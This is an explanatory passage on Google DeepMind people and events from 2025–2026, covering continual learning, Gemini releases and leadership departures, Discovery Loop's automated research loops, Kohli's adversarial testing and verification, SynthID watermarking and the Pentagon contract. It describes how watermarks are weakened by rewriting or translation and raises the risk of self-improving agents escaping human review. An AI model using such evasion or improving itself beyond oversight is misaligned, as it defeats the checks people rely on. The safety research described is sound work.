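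The team first tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a new way to shuffle the pixels and applied it to every image, so the network had to learn to read the digits again. With ordinary training, it quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Protecting all the weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

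They then trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, sometimes returning to earlier ones. Each game was worth at most 1 point, for play at human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, while the network with the penalty learned to play several of the games. The full system also had a module for recognising which game it was playing and a separate short-term memory for each game.

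The digit results have held up in a replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The method greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly slower to learn new tasks, because it makes some weights harder to change.

Hadsell ran DeepMind's robotics research before she became a vice president with broader responsibilities. Continual learning matters a lot for robots because real-world tasks can change without warning and may not recur for a long time. The laboratory's robotics models are now part of the Gemini family, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page, and Pichai singled out their progress in his August memo to staff.

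### What Vinyals thinks is missing

Ten years after that paper, Vinyals still thought AI models most lacked the ability to keep learning from real experience. He said this to the podcaster Jacob Effron in May 2026, the day after Google's I/O developer conference opened. 凤凰网's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese transcript with a summary, also reports his view that people seven years ago might well have called today's models AGI.

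He wanted training to focus more on learning new rules and adapting to new surroundings than on winning at maths or coding. For memory, he thought it more promising to give a model a personal store of knowledge to consult, something like a file system, than to train a separate set of weights for each user. Such a store would also avoid some of the forgetting that Hadsell's team had studied, because new information in a file doesn't overwrite anything in the network.

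Vinyals also doubted that images and video had reached their "GPT moment". Models learn a great deal from text, but he had not yet seen one reach the same level of understanding from pictures alone, for example by working out the law of gravity from video. Robots had a more basic problem, because picking up an object takes very precise control of force and there is almost no data on touch.

### The missing model and the lost co-leads

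At the same conference Google promised a new flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) gave the release date as "next month". Google missed that date and another in mid-July. In late July it was still testing the model with partners and said only that it would launch "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Google released several of its smaller Flash models in the meantime, but it never released Gemini 3.5 Pro.

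Gemini 3 beat all its rivals in late 2025 and alarmed OpenAI into declaring its own "code red", as Nolan recounts. But by August 2026, Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories in rankings by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory had neglected coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Company sources told Axios that low morale was also partly to blame, and one of the engineers who spoke to Nolan described working 60-hour weeks for long periods.

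The coding explanation is more convincing. Google admitted that it needed to improve in coding and agents, and independent tests showed the same weakness. Exhaustion may have worsened the delay, but the engineer said people were working those hours because they had to catch up, so the exhaustion was at least partly a result of the problem.

All three of Gemini's technical co-leads left in the same summer. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, the same week Jumper moved to Anthropic. On 5 August Dean and Vinyals left to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Ghemawat had built much of Google's early infrastructure with Dean, and Le had co-founded Google Brain and co-authored both reasoning papers. Pichai's memo named only Dean and Ghemawat, but Constantin noticed that the new company's website listed all four.

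Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the wider run of departures, including frustration at being behind and the chance to get shares in rivals before they went public. Google replied that people often move between technology companies.

According to Axios, former Google researcher Peter J. Liu wrote in a post he later deleted, "The Gemini leadership left". This was true of the co-leads, but Kavukcuoglu, who already oversaw model development, was staying. Hassabis told staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". The departures probably disrupted daily management less than Liu implied, but losing three of its most experienced researchers in about two months seriously weakened the programme's technical expertise.

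### Gemini 4

Kavukcuoglu now leads Gemini, and Google has not announced new co-leads. According to Pichai and Hassabis, he led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and on DQN, the Atari-playing system that Hadsell's team later adapted for its experiment. In SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, undersells this research by describing Kavukcuoglu as a better manager than researcher.

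He announced the next flagship on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google at first gave it only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity specialists and took part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. The company reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Bloomberg reported the same day that some employees who had tested the model found it disappointing, but Google called that inaccurate.

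Google then opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Two weeks later it announced a successor in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), which it described as its strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. Carbon became generally available on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). After months without a flagship, Google had released two in four weeks, both after the last of the co-leads had left. Much of the work must have begun while they were there, since Google was already training Gemini 4 in July.

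### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop aims to automate research. In *谷歌AI核心管理层洗牌*, a report on a Chinese technology site, 钟 (2026) writes that the company plans to start with machine learning and then move on to drug development, hardware design and clean energy. Techzine's *Google departures spell trouble for Gemini* reports that it wants to run thousands of experiments in parallel. Vinyals told Effron in May that he was already working on models that could reprogram and improve themselves, so his new job continues work he was doing at Google.

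The approach resembles AlphaEvolve's. Machine learning is a sensible place to start because a computer can run the experiments and score the results. Research on drugs and clean energy will be harder to automate because it requires physical laboratory work.

The company is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. Dean told the New York Times that being outside Google would let the founders make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

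Google still has close ties with the company. Alphabet is a founding investor, and Google is supplying computing power for at least a year and collaborating on a research framework for machine-learning systems. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion in a round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. Alphabet took part, but Dean did not disclose the size of its stake. Hinton, who wrote the distillation paper with Vinyals and Dean, also invested, so all three now have an interest in the company.

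By then Discovery Loop had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Dean wrote that his staff were at least ten times as productive per person as those he had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. The company has shared early results with only a small group of businesses, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the loops have achieved.

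## What they have said and done about the risks of AI

In May 2023, a month after Google announced the merger, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed it, as did Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, and Lila Ibrahim, then its chief operating officer. None of the six leaders is among the several hundred names on the organisation's page, which may not show every signatory.

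Dozens of their colleagues signed, so Google evidently didn't forbid it. But people decline to sign open letters for many reasons, so a missing name is not evidence that someone thinks the risk is small.

### Who is responsible for safety

Several people who ran the laboratory's safety work did sign, and the Center for AI Safety lists the jobs they held at the time. Rohin Shah led the alignment team, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Geoffrey Irving led a second alignment team, and Allan Dafoe led work on AGI strategy and governance. Anca Dragan signed as a professor at Berkeley and later became the laboratory's head of AI safety and alignment.

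Google DeepMind also has a written policy on dangerous models, the Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The laboratory tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels. Under the 2025 version, councils within Google review the response to any such signs, so being a research vice president does not in itself give someone a say.

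### Kohli on testing and proof

In his early safety work at DeepMind, Kohli treated AI failures as software bugs. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, defined a bug as any behaviour that departs from a system's specification, the description of what it is supposed to do. Engineers usually tested a neural network on examples it hadn't seen in training, which measures its average performance, but Kohli's team also wanted to know how badly it could perform in the worst case.

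In one example, an image classifier labeled a photo as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then changed each pixel by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice, and the classifier labeled the photo as a race car with the same confidence.

Random tests are unlikely to find a rare failure like this. If a system fails once in every 10,000 uses, a thousand random tests would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million uses would produce about 100 failures. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Kohli about his research, pointed out that a single mistake by an autonomous system may one day have very large consequences, which would make even a small failure rate unacceptable.

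The team built an "adversary", a program that looks for the situations in which a system does worst. They tried two versions on agents that learn by trial and error. One searched directly for conditions that would give the agent the lowest reward. The other learned from experience which situations were most likely to cause a failure and concentrated the tests there. Both could find in minutes failures that random testing might have taken days to find or missed entirely.

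In one surprising failure, agents that matched human performance at navigating 3D mazes could not reach the goal in certain very simple ones. They kept failing even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

But how much a search like this finds depends on how strong the adversary is. Many image classifiers that seemed robust against weak attacks had an accuracy of essentially 0% against stronger ones. Even if a strong adversary finds no failures, that doesn't prove there are none.

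### A worked example

The team turned to verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input in a given range. There are far too many inputs to check one at a time, so interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce, layer by layer.

A tiny example network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and each can vary by 0.1 in either direction. The network calculates h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, replacing any negative result with zero. Its final score is s = h₁ − h₂, and a score above zero means "sloth".

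| Value | Range from interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| s | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The lowest possible score is above zero, so the network will answer "sloth" for every permitted input. No adversary, however clever, can change that.

The bounds on s are wider than they need to be. To get 0.2, the method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but the first occurs only when x₁ is 0.4 and the second only when x₁ is 0.6. If the requirement were a score of at least 0.3, the network would meet it, but the method would fail to prove it. In a network with many layers, the extra width can build up until the bounds are useless.

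Real networks use the same arithmetic on a larger scale. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights W and adds b, a range with centre μ and half-width r becomes

centre = Wμ + b

half-width = |W|r

where |W| is the same grid with the minus signs removed. This is quick enough to repeat throughout training, so engineers can penalise a network whenever its bounds leave room for a wrong answer. On the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, Kohli and colleagues used such training to beat the previous best results for provable error, the highest error rate that any attacker could cause.

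They also had a slower method that gives tighter bounds. It looks for the largest possible violation of a requirement. Finding this exactly is usually too hard, so the method solves a related problem whose answer can be too high but never too low. If that answer shows no violation, the network meets the requirement. If it shows one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may still meet the requirement.

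The team acknowledged the work's two serious limits. Verification didn't scale easily to the large networks of 2019, and today's language models are far bigger. Verification also needs a precisely written requirement. "The label must not change when the pixels change slightly" is easy to express in mathematics, but "do not mislead the user" is not. The team hoped that future systems would learn specifications from partial instructions and human feedback.

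The proofs therefore offer little assurance about a system like Gemini. The adversarial testing is easier to apply, since a tester can search for a chatbot's worst answers without proving anything about its network. Ghahramani's research on dropout dealt with a related danger, that a network can give wrong answers with high confidence.

Kohli argued in *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that scientific AI needs a "harness", a reliable evaluator that can separate a model's brilliant ideas from its hallucinations. Such an evaluator matters as much for good science as for safety.

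### SynthID and AlphaFold 3

Kohli also worked on SynthID, a tool against misuse that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. He co-wrote the paper describing the version for text, published in *Nature* in October 2024.

A language model usually chooses each word at random from a list of likely ones. SynthID uses a secret key and the last few words to give every candidate a score that looks random. In the simplest version, each score is 0 or 1. The system draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, while marked text can average up to 0.75 because the winner scores 0 only when both candidates do. The real system runs many rounds of this contest for each word, and anyone with the key can check a text by calculating its scores.

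Google DeepMind tested its text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, and users rated the watermarked and unmarked replies about equally. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm quality, but the trial didn't test whether someone determined to remove it could do so.

The method works less well when the model is almost certain of the next word, because both candidates will usually be the same and the contest between them leaves no trace. Short texts and factual answers are therefore harder to identify. Heavy rewriting or translation also weakens the watermark, and someone who wants to avoid it can use a model that doesn't add one.

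AlphaFold 3 raised a different concern, that a system that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules could in principle help someone design a toxin. Google DeepMind announced in May 2024 that it had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry about the possible risks. It initially offered the system only through a website, and many scientists complained that they couldn't check the published results without the code. Google DeepMind released the code that November but gave the trained model only to academics who applied for it.

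### Vinyals on everyday harms

In December 2025, while he was still a Gemini co-lead, Vinyals told the Catalan newspaper Ara that all technologies have "dual uses", good and bad (*Oriol Vinyals*, 2025). Asked about students who use AI to cheat, he talked about people who live hours from the nearest university and could now have a personal tutor. He added that Google tests its tools and looks for potential problems before releasing them.

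He accepted that AI makes mistakes and that people who learn a subject only from AI won't be able to spot them. He praised a professor in Barcelona who gives students two AI-generated solutions in an exam and asks them to find the errors. But he predicted that AI "won't make mistakes" in the future. That prediction is hard to reconcile with Kohli's research, which found that a system can do very well on average and still fail badly in particular cases.

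The interviewer then raised the cases of people who had died by suicide after advice from a chatbot. Vinyals replied that any very widely used tool risks being misused and that a minority will always "fall into the most extreme cases". He added that the most common uses are positive. He is probably right about that, but his answer doesn't address scale. If one user in a million comes to serious harm, a service with a billion users harms a thousand people. His answer also treats the extreme cases as almost inevitable, even though a company can change how its chatbot responds to someone in distress.

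He was more careful at home. He told Ara that he did not yet let his three-year-old daughter use screens, because he first wanted to understand how technology affects children. But he did read her nursery class a story about AlphaFold that Gemini had written.

He said that Google's sixth-generation AI chips needed a thirtieth of the power its second-generation chips used for the same computation. But he also said that demand for AI was growing exponentially, so total consumption could still rise. He expected AI to help offset this by speeding up research on fusion and superconductors, though that is still largely a hope.

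Vinyals did not think current models were conscious but thought future ones might be. The interview did not cover whether people could lose control of AI, or whether companies were developing it too fast.

### Automating AI research

Those questions became more pressing when he left to co-found Discovery Loop, because the company aims to automate AI research. The worry is that AI systems could improve one another faster than people can check them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that AGI "could rapidly self-improve and vastly surpass human capability". He said people were much closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them.

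Aguirre called Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety an "admirable effort" but said that "much more is needed". That October his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks and later passed 134,000.

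On its home page, *Continuous Exploration*, Discovery Loop says that its systems should eventually be able to handle any experiment with a measurable outcome, and that it wants AI to be "a deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". It does not describe its goal as superintelligence. Neither the page nor Dean's December post about the company's funding discusses the dangers of automating research. The founders may well have discussed them elsewhere, and most companies would not bring them up in a fundraising announcement.

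Dean wrote in the post that the company's own software gives it "complete control over how experiments and code changes are authored", and over when and where experiments run. A company with this control could, in principle, record what its agents do and stop them, but Dean presented it as a way to work faster and to let the systems improve automatically. He did not say how much of the agents' work people review before the company uses it, which matters more for safety than the number of loops it has run.

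### The Pentagon contract

The biggest public argument about risk at Google DeepMind in 2026 concerned the military. On 1 May, days after Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon, the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies that would provide AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

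Alex Turner, the researcher who had tried to enlist Dean against the deal, later resigned and published a long account of his campaign, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon. After Google signed the deal, Hassabis maintained that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner responded that Google could work with Western democracies without accepting every demand from the Trump administration.

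In a related dispute, the Pentagon had put pressure on Anthropic, and Dean signed an amicus brief (a legal argument from someone outside the case) supporting the company.

A Google director also resigned in June over the new contracts, saying that the company's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that Liguori objected to military work already under way, not to a speculative AI apocalypse.

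Jumper announced his move to Anthropic the same month the director resigned, but he gave no reason, so the move can't be counted as a protest.
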